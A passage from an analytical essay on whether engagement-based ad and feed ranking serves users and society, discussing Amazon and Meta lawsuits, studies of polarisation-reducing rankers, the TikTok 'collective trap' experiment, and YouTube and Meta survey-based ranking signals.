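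Fewer ads are also not always better for viewers, since someone searching for a plumber may want to see plumbers' ads. In an experiment by Navdeep Sahni and Charles Zhang, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, users of a search engine who saw the normal number of ads were more satisfied with it than users who saw 17% fewer.

### Better articles and more advertising sales

Articles placed near an ad can also change the ad's value. Iizuka, Seki and Kato (2021), in *The Effect of News Article Quality on Ad Consumption*, tested this on Gunosy, a popular Japanese news app. Three members of the company's content team chose 537 high-quality articles that all three agreed were credible, objective and honestly headlined. For a month, the app inserted such articles into the top three places of the feed for a random group of users, while the other group saw the usual ranking.

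People clicked more on ads and less on articles. The article click rate fell by 3.19% among iPhone users and 4.13% among Android users, while advertising revenue per user rose by 3.61% and 5.59%, respectively. A team that judged the change by article clicks would have rejected it, even though it made the company more money.

Iizuka and colleagues offer two explanations, which have different implications for readers. Good articles may make people trust the app and its ads. Or sensational articles may take attention away from the ads, in which case replacing them with duller articles would help the ads as much as replacing them with better ones. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because no group saw dull, low-quality articles.

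The study also didn't survey readers about whether they were better off. The increase in purchases and other responses was statistically significant only for financial services ads, a category where the company had wanted to grow. Readers may have found suitable savings accounts, or bought financial products they didn't need because the news above the ads looked trustworthy.

### Amazon's search ads

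The US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint* (2023), filed with 17 states, alleges that Amazon knowingly made its search results worse by replacing relevant results with paid ones. It alleges that many of these were ads that staff called "defects" because they were irrelevant, and that the change steered shoppers towards more expensive products.

The complaint quotes Amazon executives writing of "harm to consumers" and of "barely relevant sponsored content" crowding out helpful results. Vice reproduces two of the examples it quotes: an ad for a Los Angeles Lakers shirt in a search for a Seattle Seahawks one, and an ad for buck urine in the first sponsored slot for "water bottles". According to the complaint, Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, told his executives to "accept more defects". The FTC's explanation is that the ads were worth billions.

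Fortune (2023) quotes a further allegation that ad revenue "eclipsed" the revenue Amazon lost by making shopping worse. If so, sales reflected some of the harm to shoppers, but Amazon gave ad revenue more weight. A better measure of shoppers' interests would have changed nothing unless Amazon had also given those interests more weight.

Amazon says the lawsuit attacks policies meant to match competitors' prices promptly, according to Top Class Actions. This answers the main charges, which concern pricing and Amazon's delivery service for sellers. The complaint cites the ads as an example of harm to customers, so a ruling may not settle whether showing them was wrong. No court has decided the case. Rhodes (2026) reported in *Price Fixing* at the end of November that both sides had filed their final answers before a trial without a jury, due to begin in Seattle on 29 March 2027.

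On 31 August 2026, the FTC and 22 states alleged that Amazon had been adding hidden surcharges to its ad auctions since 2019. Amazon had told advertisers that the winner would pay just over the next highest bid. The FTC says that by 2024 winners of the main type of search ad were paying their full bid about 80% of the time. It quotes an employee as writing that "the benefit to Amazon comes at the cost of advertisers".

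Amazon says the FTC misunderstands how advertisers operate and relies on "patently false" claims (Knapp, 2026, *Amazon Disputes FTC Lawsuit Over Sponsored Ads as 'Misguided' and 'Patently False'*). According to News From The States, Amazon also says the average cost of a click stayed flat from 2019 to 2024 after inflation, but this doesn't show what the cost would have been without the surcharges. Amazon further argues that the minimum prices helped the most relevant ads win over those with the highest bids. If so, shoppers may have gained from the same rule that cost advertisers money. Amazon could show this by comparing the ads that won with those that would have won without the minimum prices.

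### Meta's revenue from scam ads

According to internal documents reported by Reuters (Horwitz, 2025), Meta projected in late 2024 that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. It also estimated that its users saw 15 billion scam ads a day. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, quotes a narrower figure from the same reporting, about $7 billion a year from "higher risk" ads, which show clear signs of fraud.

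According to the Australian Computer Society's (ACS) account of the documents, Meta banned advertisers only when it was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged other suspects higher prices. An advertiser it considered 90% likely to be a fraud could therefore keep advertising. Meta's ad personalisation system also treats a click as a sign of interest, so people who clicked on a scam ad then saw more of them.

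Higher prices can deter some scammers, but the auction favours those who take the most from their victims. Suppose 2% of people who click on an honest shop's ad buy something, and the shop makes $40 per sale. It can afford up to 80 cents per click. If 1% of people who click on a scam lose $500, the scammer can pay up to $5. With equal click rates, Meta would have to make the scammer's clicks more than six times as expensive before the honest shop could win. Below that level, a higher surcharge earns Meta more from each click on the scam.

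On 22 October 2026, Rhode Island became the first US state to sue Meta over such ads. California's Santa Clara County had filed a similar case in May. In *Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, the Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges that Meta knew about the fraud and used its data to help advertisers reach the people most likely to respond. The lawsuit's headline figures come from Reuters, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

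*Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising* (Horwitz and Paul, 2026) reports that Meta calls the suit "unfounded" and says it leaves out much of what the company does to fight scams. Meta says it has removed more than 159 million scam ads and expanded its checks on advertisers. That figure is a number of ads, so it can't be compared with the 15 billion a day, which is the number of times people see them. A single ad may appear millions of times before Meta removes it.

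### When do the interests coincide?

The interests of the shopper, the advertiser and the platform align most easily when a relevant ad leads the shopper to a product she is glad to have bought. The advertiser makes a sale and may gain a regular customer, and the platform earns money without making her less likely to click on later ads. A scammer needs only one payment, so his interests diverge from hers as soon as she clicks.

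A platform has a financial reason to avoid harming users only if the harm loses it more money than it gains. Suppose an irrelevant ad earns a shop 2 cents each time it appears, and each customer who leaves costs the shop $10 in future profit. If one viewer in 1,000 leaves because of the ad, the shop loses 1 cent per showing from departures, so the ad is still profitable. If three in 1,000 leave, it loses 3 cents and should stop running the ad. The ad may be equally annoying in both cases, but in the second, customers have a better alternative. The FTC's argument against Amazon relies on this reasoning, because it says that in a competitive market, worse service would have given rivals a chance to win customers.

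Google's users could respond to poor ads by ignoring later ones, without leaving the service, and Google lost money each time they did. It still needed months-long experiments to detect the loss. If someone loses $500 to a scam on Facebook, Meta loses at most the future profit from her use of the service, and nothing if she blames only the scammer. Rhode Island is asking the court to penalize Meta for each violation and make it repay consumers and give up its gains from the ads, which would make the company bear costs that its revenue figures leave out.

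## Does a feed that serves its users also serve society?

A feed can please everyone who uses it and still harm other people. Suppose a false rumour about a clinic gives each of 10,000 readers a minute's amusement, worth 1 unit of welfare, while the resulting abuse and lost patients reduce the welfare of each of the clinic's 50 staff by 400 units. The readers gain 10,000 units in total and the staff lose 20,000. A survey of the readers would miss the staff's loss, however well it measured the readers' own welfare.

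Users can harm one another too. When someone enjoys insulting her political opponents, most of the harm falls on the people she insults. People also adapt their posts to what the feed ranks highly, which changes what everyone else can read. Some people may use a service only because others do, and would be happier if nobody used it.

### A collective trap

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, tested that last possibility on American college students in the summer of 2023. Suppose a student's welfare is zero if TikTok doesn't exist, −2 if she uses it along with everyone else, and −5 if everyone else uses it and she doesn't, because she misses the jokes and the invitations. She keeps her account, since −2 is better than −5, and would want a payment worth 3 to give it up. Economists who value a service by that payment would record a benefit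 of 3, even though she is 2 worse off than if TikTok didn't exist.

The experiment covered 371 students who actively used TikTok and 235 who actively used Instagram. Each chose repeatedly between keeping their account and deactivating it for four weeks for money, and the researchers said they would carry out some of the choices. In the first choices, everyone else kept their accounts. Next, students had to suppose that the researchers had asked all participating students at their university to deactivate for pay. Finally, each student chose between leaving everything unchanged and having all participants deactivate, themselves included. They could demand money for the group deactivation or offer to pay for it.

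| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted for quitting alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted if the others had offers to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount users would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users willing to pay for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The average student who used TikTok wanted $55 to leave alone but would have paid $24 for everyone to leave together. Students' most common reason for still using the apps was fear of missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on navigation apps such as Google Maps to test whether students just disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits. Students also valued those apps less if everyone left together, but the value stayed large and positive.

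The averages probably make the two services look worse than they are, because only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and people who love an app are less likely to volunteer to lose it. But selection doesn't explain the whole result, since 39% of the Instagram users who refused also said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. A bigger problem is that the group choice was nearly hypothetical. It would take effect only if two thirds of a university's students signed up, and the recruiting company's panel covered only about 7% of undergraduates at these colleges. Participants in the Instagram experiment put the chance at around 45%, which was too high. Those who thought it more likely were more in favor of a world without the app, so other participants' doubts may have hidden some of the effect.

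People without accounts can lose as well. The Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* reports that non-users would pay $67 for others to leave TikTok and $39 for others to leave Instagram. This is a summary, and its figures differ slightly from the paper's. The Instagram figure deserves little weight because the paper's final sample included only 25 people who didn't use Instagram.

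This problem isn't specific to ranking, and an Instagram with a chronological feed might trap people just as well. But it weakens the argument from retention, because a trapped student opens the app every day, just as a delighted one does. A company can even raise the apparent value of its product by making life worse for people who don't use it. If the harm to the student from being left out rises from 5 to 8, the payment she would need to quit doubles from 3 to 6, although using the app is no better than before. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that Apple's green message bubbles, which mark out people who don't own an iPhone, may work this way.

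### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

The broadest evidence on whether a different ranking would do society more good comes from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). Its main target was affective polarisation, the tendency to like one's own party's supporters and dislike the other's. From September 2024 to February 2025, which included the US presidential election, 9,386 people used Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers with a browser extension installed. The extension intercepted the top 30 to 50 items from each platform and sent them to the researchers' server, which could reorder them, delete some or add others. A control group saw the platforms' usual order. Everyone else got one of five rankers, which used language models to find posts to promote.

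Expert judges chose three of the rankers from a competition among researchers. The team picked the other two, which use comment-scoring software from Google's Jigsaw unit and received part of their funding from it. Several of the five rankers rely on bridging, or favouring content that people on opposing sides both value or that helps them understand each other.

| Ranker | What it did | Change in polarisation (standard deviations) |
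|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, identity attacks and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals take typically conservative positions, or the reverse | Not significant |
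| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected average Republicans and Democrats both to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news on topics the user followed, from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

All five estimates pointed towards less polarisation. The experiment was too small to show that any ranker beat another, so the two with significant results aren't necessarily the best. The most reliable results come from pooling the five groups, which the researchers had planned in advance.

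| Outcome, all rankers together | Change against the control group |
|---|---|
| Index of affective polarisation | −0.027 standard deviations |
| Gap in warmth between own party and other party, on a 100-point scale | −1.5 points |
| General trust in other people, on a 100-point scale | +1.7 points |
| Reported experience of the platforms | −0.038 standard deviations |
| Active time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
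| Active time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Active time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, beliefs about others' support for it | No significant change |

The measures of society's interest, the user's interest and the company's interest moved in different directions. People became slightly less polarised and slightly more trusting, but liked the platforms slightly less. Time spent rose by about 19 seconds a day per user on X and fell by about 22 on Facebook. The conflict was sharpest for the Add News ranker. Its effect on polarisation is a reason to adopt it, but users' reports are a reason to reject it, because it lowered their experience by 0.068 standard deviations, more than the average ranker did. Judged by time spent, it would probably be worth adopting on X but not on Facebook.

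Nobody knows why X differed. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's current ranking may not be on the Pareto frontier, the set of rankings that can't be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. X's ranking wasn't on the frontier if a different ranking could increase time spent and reduce polarisation at once. That conclusion is reasonable for time spent on a computer, but a company would also want to know the effects on phone use and revenue before acting on it.

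The decline in experience came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes (−0.064). The team's newsletter post, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that news about the other side is a bit depressing and that the rankers never went through a cycle of user testing. Both rankers also showed posts from strangers in places that might have gone to posts from accounts the user had chosen. The ranker that moved toxic posts down and constructive ones up had no significant effect on experience, so it may be possible to reduce polarisation without making users' experience worse.

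If the index followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.027 standard deviations would mean that a random person with a new ranker was less polarised than a random person in the control group about 50.8% of the time. Stray and colleagues prefer to compare the effect with the long-term trend. The gap in warmth between the parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year for four decades, so a 1.5-point reduction undoes two and a half years of the increase. Both descriptions are accurate, but the second sounds much larger because the yearly increase is also small.

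The polarisation result is also the least certain of the three main findings. It was significant at the 5% level, while the changes in experience and in time on X were significant at the 1% level. The researchers had named ten primary outcomes, and ten independent tests at the 5% level have about a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive when nothing has changed. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, in January 2025, although dropout rates were similar across groups. The main support for the result comes from an earlier experiment that also altered feeds through a browser extension and found something similar.

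### Why some experiments moved attitudes and others didn't

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only hostile political posts on X in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025 under another title). In the summer of 2024, they had a language model check political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, opposition to working with it and support for undemocratic practices. They counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw.

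The researchers altered the feeds for a week after three days of ordinary use. In one experiment, with 727 people, they pushed hostile posts so far down that the treated group saw 91% fewer than its control group. In the other, with 529 people, they added hostile posts, and the treated group saw 23% more. People who saw fewer felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Anger, measured by short questions inside the feed, fell by about 5 points out of 100 among those who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 among those who saw more. By the end-of-study survey, the emotional differences were no longer detectable.

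The near symmetry is persuasive because a general reaction to taking part wouldn't push the two groups in opposite directions, and three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. But the estimates are imprecise, and the gain in warmth could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The experiment found no significant effect on sessions, likes, reposts or time spent, but it was too small to rule out changes large enough to matter to a platform.

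The 1.5 points found by Stray and colleagues and the 2.1 found by Piccardi and colleagues measure different things, though Stray and colleagues present both as signs of a repeatable effect. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth towards the other party. Stray and colleagues measured the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, which also shrinks if people cool towards their own party, as participants did in their study, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

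Both results contrast with experiments that academics ran with Meta during the 2020 US election. In separate tests on Facebook and Instagram, they replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed reshared posts or political advertisements. The tests changed what people saw, often by a lot, but none detectably changed polarisation. AdNews' *STUDY* (2026) reports another null result, published in *Science Advances* in July 2026. Researchers cut posts from untrustworthy sources by about 70% for more than 15,000 Facebook and Instagram users over three months. Beliefs in false claims, trust in mainstream media and polarisation did not change, even among people who had seen the most misinformation beforehand.

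One explanation, which the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team favours, is that these treatments didn't target the content that matters. A chronological feed stops favouring posts that draw reactions, but it doesn't remove hostile posts or add constructive ones. In the 2020 tests, it also raised the share of political posts.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either X's ranked feed or its chronological one, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. About a quarter of the users had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

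Switching on the algorithmic feed raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and made opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative. For example, people became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching it off changed none of these opinions, although the group that did so was three times as large. Affective polarisation didn't change in either group.

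The asymmetry seems to come from whom people follow. X's algorithm showed users 20% more conservative posts than the chronological feed did, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organisations. People newly exposed to it began following conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. Someone who switches the algorithm off still follows those accounts, so she continues to see their posts. If the same is true of Facebook, the 2020 experiments measured the effect of switching off a ranking years after it had influenced whom users followed.

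The people who started on the chronological feed had actively chosen it, so they may react differently from other users. Gauthier and colleagues found that age, education and similar traits didn't explain the difference, but they couldn't rule out personality as a cause.

| | Treatment | Length | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2020 | Chronological feed and other simple changes | About three months | No detectable change |
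| Gauthier and colleagues, 2023 | X's algorithm on or off | Seven weeks | No change, but switching on moved opinions to the right |
| Piccardi and colleagues, 2024 | Hostile political posts moved down or up | One week | Fell or rose |
| Stray and colleagues, 2024–25 | Five rankers that promoted constructive posts or news | Six months | Fell slightly |

The type of treatment fits the pattern better than the length of the experiment does. Both experiments that reduced polarisation picked out posts by their content, and the shortest experiment had one of the clearest effects. The choice of outcome also matters, because Gauthier and colleagues would have reported that X's algorithm had no political effect if they had measured only polarisation.

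### Whose values does X's feed promote?

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X users' values with the values expressed in their feeds. In August 2026 several news outlets reported, based on this study, that X feeds its users "ragebait", but the study did not measure anything so dramatic. In September and October 2024, 715 American users filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model then judged which values each post in their feeds expressed. The researchers correlated each person's ranking of the values with the values in posts from accounts they followed, posts that X's algorithm promoted and posts they reacted to. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

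Posts from followed accounts correlated moderately with people's values, at 0.30 for both parties. The algorithm's selection from those posts correlated negatively with users' values, at −0.15 on average.

| Correlation with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the user liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the user reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
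| Posts the user replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain the gap between the parties. Under this explanation, Democrats argue with posts that offend them, and the algorithm, which gives replies a high weight, then shows them more such posts. Replies would then be a particularly bad proxy, since they would bring users more of what they object to. But the study is observational, and Epstein told 404 Media that he didn't know why the gap exists. X may carry more right-wing posts. The evidence on replies is also thin. The data on individual behaviour contain 961 reactions from 149 people, and if replies made up 6.8% of them, as they did of engagement in the study, that is about 65 replies.

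Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) overstates the data in saying that users engage more with content they disagree with. Likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies, went mainly to posts that matched users' values.

Correcting the mismatch between X's feed and its users' values might not benefit society. The research team has built a browser extension that reorders feeds by the user's stated values, and Epstein warns that it could produce feeds that merely echo personal tastes. A user might love such a feed yet understand her neighbours less because of it. The match between posts and values measures only how well a feed suits its reader, so it would be highest for a committed extremist whose feed contained only extremist posts.

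### How ranking changes what people post

All these experiments changed the feeds of a tiny fraction of each platform's users without changing the supply of posts. In his November 2026 commentary *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, Clementson argues that they therefore miss a second effect of ranking. A ranked feed gives some messages more attention, people who post learn which ones spread, and the messages available to everyone gradually change. He calls engagement ranking a "selection environment". On this view, ranking could do little to persuade any one reader over a few months and still seriously damage what there is to read.

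A hypothetical platform shows why an experiment on individual users can't detect how ranking changes what people post. At first, 20 of every 100 posts are angry. The ranked feed shows an angry post three times as often as a calm one, while the chronological feed shows both equally often. Each month, a tenth of the people who post calmly notice that angry posts get more attention and start posting angrily.

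| | Angry posts on the chronological feed | Angry posts on the ranked feed | Difference an experiment finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 43% | 23 points |
| After a year | 77% | 91% | 14 points |

After a year, ranking has raised the share by 71 points, from the 20% it would still be without any ranking. A researcher who compared the two feeds at that point would conclude that ranking added only 14 points, less than it did at the start. The comparison misses the rest because the control group reads posts by the same authors, who have already adapted to the ranked feed.

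Evidence supports parts of this story. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) reviews research showing that users quickly learn that attention-grabbing posts, including inaccurate ones, earn likes, and that sharing them can become a habit. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio) models how users' behavior and the visibility a ranking gives to posts affect each other, and finds that giving more weight to likes and reshares amplifies misinformation. X's decision to label posts that push readers to reply suggests that the company sees authors responding to its weights. The size of the combined effect on a real platform remains unknown. Measuring it would require changing the ranking for whole communities of authors and readers, or studying a platform when it changes the ranking for everybody.

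Stray and colleagues expect the supply effect to add to the benefit of their rankers. If a platform adopted one of them for everyone, politicians and journalists would have a reason to write more constructively, and less polarised users would share less polarising material. The experiment also could not be run on phones, where most people use social media. Stray and colleagues therefore think the true benefit would exceed 0.027 standard deviations.

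That may be right about phones and sharing, but authors could respond to the new ranking in a worse way. They would have a reason to write whatever the software scores as compassionate and curious, and adding "I'm genuinely curious" to an insult is easier than writing a post that shows curiosity. Facebook's 2018 formula was meant to reward exchanges between friends, but it also rewarded furious comments. Hardly any authors in the experiment knew that the rankers existed, so none were trying to raise their scores. The software therefore scored posts under unusually favourable conditions.

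### Who decides that less polarisation is better?

Researchers and the judges they appointed made the judgement here that lower polarisation is a gain for society. Someone could object that hostility is sometimes deserved. If a party starts locking up journalists, public anger gives it a reason to stop, and a feed that made voters feel warmer towards it would do harm. Even when hostility isn't deserved, it's far from obvious that a company should adjust how citizens feel about political parties.

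Stray and colleagues reply that disagreement is a basic part of democracy and that they want to make conflict constructive, not remove it or enforce consensus. They argue that affective polarisation, in which disagreement hardens into loyalty to one side and hostility to the other, increases intolerance, reduces trust, makes compromise difficult and can lead to violence. They acknowledge that other scholars have found limited evidence that it weakens support for democratic norms or encourages political violence.

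The reply is a good answer to the charge of enforcing consensus, but the measure doesn't fit the aim very well. A gap in warmth records how people feel about the parties, and it could be equally small in a society that argues constructively and in one that has stopped caring. It also falls by the same amount whether people warm to the other party or cool towards their own. In the experiment it fell while empathy and support for partisan violence showed no significant change. This is what one would expect if the sceptical scholars were right, though effects on those outcomes may also have been too small to detect. Affective polarisation is a proxy for the health of a democracy, and a platform that maximised its reduction could run into the same trouble as one that maximises clicks, since the easiest way to lower it might be to hide politics altogether.

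A stronger reply is that every available ranking affects political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues found that X's ordinary algorithm moved opinions to the right, and nobody consented to that either. Keeping an engagement ranking is also a decision about what citizens see, made by people with other aims. This undermines the assumption that doing nothing is neutral, but it doesn't show that researchers should decide instead.

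Epstein and colleagues suggest that a feed might follow the values of its designers, the average user, or each individual user. Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are trying the third option with GreenEarth, a new project building open-source software that will let people on Bluesky and related apps pick a prosocial feed or make their own. Letting users choose their feed addresses much of the worry about manipulation. It does less for people outside the feed, like the clinic's staff, because a reader who enjoys the rumour has little reason to choose a ranking that would hide it.

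## Can surveys, retention and other signals supply a better proxy?

YouTube has changed what its recommender maximises several times, and each change fixed a fault in the previous proxy. Until 2012 it designed its suggestions to get views, which in practice meant clicks. Cristos Goodrow, writing for YouTube in 2021, gives the example of a tennis fan who clicks on what looks like footage of a Wimbledon match and finds someone in a bedroom talking about it. She keeps trying other videos with the same result, and each one counts as a view.

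In March 2012 YouTube changed its suggested videos to favour watch time, and it later did the same for search. Views immediately fell by 20%. The new ranking also counted the time people spent on the videos they watched next, so creators had less to gain from padding a video, or from shortening it so that more viewers would finish it. In August 2012 YouTube warned creators that these tactics might backfire.

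Watch time accounted for the videos people abandoned, but it did not measure whether they were glad to have watched the videos they kept watching. Goodrow had once equated longer viewing with happier viewers, but in his 2021 post he mentions nights he stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

YouTube later introduced "valued watchtime", which is based on surveys asking viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. It counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars. This excludes time viewers say they wasted, but longer viewing still counts for more. Forty minutes spent on a four-star video count ten times as much as four minutes spent on a five-star one. Viewers also rate one video at a time, so someone who meant to watch one clip but watched thirty could give every clip four stars and still regret watching so many.

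### Quality scores and long-run retention

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions that staff from seven platforms and a group of researchers reached at a one-day workshop. Much of the public evidence it cites comes from leaked Facebook documents.

The best-supported alternative to engagement is a quality score that is the same for every viewer, such as the probability that a headline is clickbait. Facebook removed some of its quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, they were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than users who had kept the quality scores. YouTube saw a faster reversal when it demoted tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was higher than in a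 comparison group.

A two-week A/B test would probably have counted against the quality terms in both cases. Ravi Iyer, formerly of Meta, says in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024) that it is hard to convince people that something bad for their current metrics will be good in two years.

Long-run retention is therefore a better proxy than a month of engagement, because it reflects some harms that take time to drive people away. But satisfied users and the students who would have paid for everyone to leave TikTok can still both count as retained.

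Quality terms also complicate the comparison between ranked and chronological feeds. In Meta's 2020 experiments, the chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. But Meta's ranked feeds included quality terms as well as predicted engagement, so the difference can't be attributed to predicted engagement alone. Who engages with content can also signal its quality. Facebook found in 2020 that content popular with a politically mixed audience tended to be of much higher quality than content popular with one side. The bridging rankers that slightly reduced polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge build on the same idea.

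A more direct approach would be to ask people how they are doing and keep whichever ranking leaves them better off, but a single ranking change barely affects their answers. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 switch to meaningful social interactions and found no difference in general well-being between people with and without the new ranking. Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect of ranking changes on such broad outcomes below 0.05 standard deviations. By the usual rule of thumb, detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 answers in each group, and detecting one of 0.01 takes about 157,000. Few platforms could collect that many for every small change, so most surveys that feed into rankings ask about single items.

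### How a few answers become a ranking signal

Even a large platform gets answers about only a tiny fraction of what it shows. It fills in the rest as follows.

1. It shows a short question, such as "Was this worth your time?", after a random sample of posts.
2. It trains a model to predict the answers from data about the viewer, the post and what the viewer did with it.
3. The model predicts an answer for every candidate post, including for people who have never filled in a survey.
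4. The platform multiplies the prediction by a weight and adds it to the post's score.

Posts A and B from the earlier example scored 0.15 and 0.29 when replies had a weight of 5. Suppose the model also gives A a 60% chance of a favourable survey answer and B a 20% chance. If the survey has a weight of 0.5, A scores 0.45 and B scores 0.39, so A moves ahead. With a weight of 0.3, B stays first, so someone still has to decide how much the new evidence from the survey should count.

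Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used item surveys, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found the practice "far from pervasive" across recommenders more widely.

Predictions of survey answers are rough. One platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at about 0.2. If both follow a bell curve, the post with the best prediction out of 1,000 would, on average, get an answer only 0.65 standard deviations above the mean. But this correlation doesn't measure how well the predictions track a post's value to the user. Suppose an answer reflects that value plus random noise from moods and careless taps, and that answers have a correlation of 0.6 with value. Because the noise lowers the correlation between predictions and single answers, the predictions would have a higher correlation with value, at 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or about 0.33. If the model has instead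 learned to spot features that earn good answers without benefiting the user, such as flattery of the user's opinions, its predictions could have zero correlation with value.

Facebook has some evidence that predicted survey answers help. In a 15-day test in 2020, it added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms at the workshop also said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence of such a correlation.

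#### Who answers, and what they are asked

People who answer surveys differ from people who skip them. Suppose half of an app's users are heavy users, who answer 20% of surveys and give favourable answers 80% of the time. The other half are light users, who answer 5% of surveys and give favourable answers 40% of the time. The raw average is 72% favourable, but the true figure is 60%. The platform can correct this by giving each light user's answer four times the weight, but it can't correct for differences it doesn't record. If the most annoyed light users are also the quickest to close the survey, the corrected figure is still too high. The survey also misses people who have left the service.

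Survey answers also depend on wording. Workshop participants said they got different answers depending on whether they asked people if a post made them angry or if it would make others angry. They also found it hard to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube has tried a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding", on which four of the five options are favourable.

Companies can also pick survey wording that supports their own view of quality. Publishing the wordings they rejected, along with the results, would make this easier to detect.

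### A survey about coming back

In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta built a survey question around retention. They asked people who had just received a video recommendation how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like it. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025, and reweighted them to correct for differences between people who answered and people who didn't. In interviews before the survey, seven of eight people could reliably tell the question apart from two similar ones.

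They then tested whether an answer helped predict if the person would come back and watch videos the next day. The baseline model already included the person's activity over the previous 28 days and earlier the same day.

| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "How likely are you to return?" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
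| Plus "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus "Does it match your interests?" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. To use it in the live feed, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a second model to predict the answers. If the predicted chance of a favourable answer exceeds 0.76, the video's score gets a fixed boost. If the chance is below 0.38, the score falls in proportion to the shortfall, so a video at 0.18 loses twice as much as one at 0.28. Videos in between keep their usual score, because the predictions are too uncertain to act on.

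In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, or about one extra session in every 3,300. Likes rose by 0.17%, reported content fell by 1.4%, and "not interested" feedback fell by 2.6%. (Bakhshi and colleagues also call these figures percentage points, but percentages are more plausible for events as rare as reports.)

The fall in complaints is the best sign that users benefited. But the model that predicts survey answers uses negative feedback as an input, so some of the improvement may have come from giving that feedback more influence. Bakhshi and colleagues report no third group whose feed used the same data without the survey.

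The first result, the gain from 78% to 83%, came from people's actual answers, while the second came from a live feed that used predicted answers, based mostly on data the platform already had. Bakhshi and colleagues found that the actual answers overlapped little with any single engagement signal, and count this in the survey's favour. But the low overlap also means that a model that predicts the answers from behaviour may lose much of what is new in them. In the live feed, the survey mainly changes how the system weighs its existing data.

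The larger problem is that Bakhshi and colleagues judged the question mainly by how well it predicted next-day return, which doesn't measure welfare. Asking whether something was "worth your time" comes closer to measuring welfare, but that question failed by this standard. Any good measure of welfare will predict return badly if people keep coming back to things they don't value, which is when a platform most needs such a measure. The woman who watched thirty clips could truthfully say she was very likely to return. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover only the short term and don't establish longer-run value to users.

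### How much weight should each signal get?

A platform with clicks, likes and predicted survey answers has to combine them somehow. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, work out the best weights in a model where two publishers compete for one user's attention. On reflection, the user would value one publisher's item more, and the platform wants to rank that item first. Three properties of each behaviour matter:

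- **Value-faithfulness** is how much more likely the user is to do it with the better item than with the worse one.
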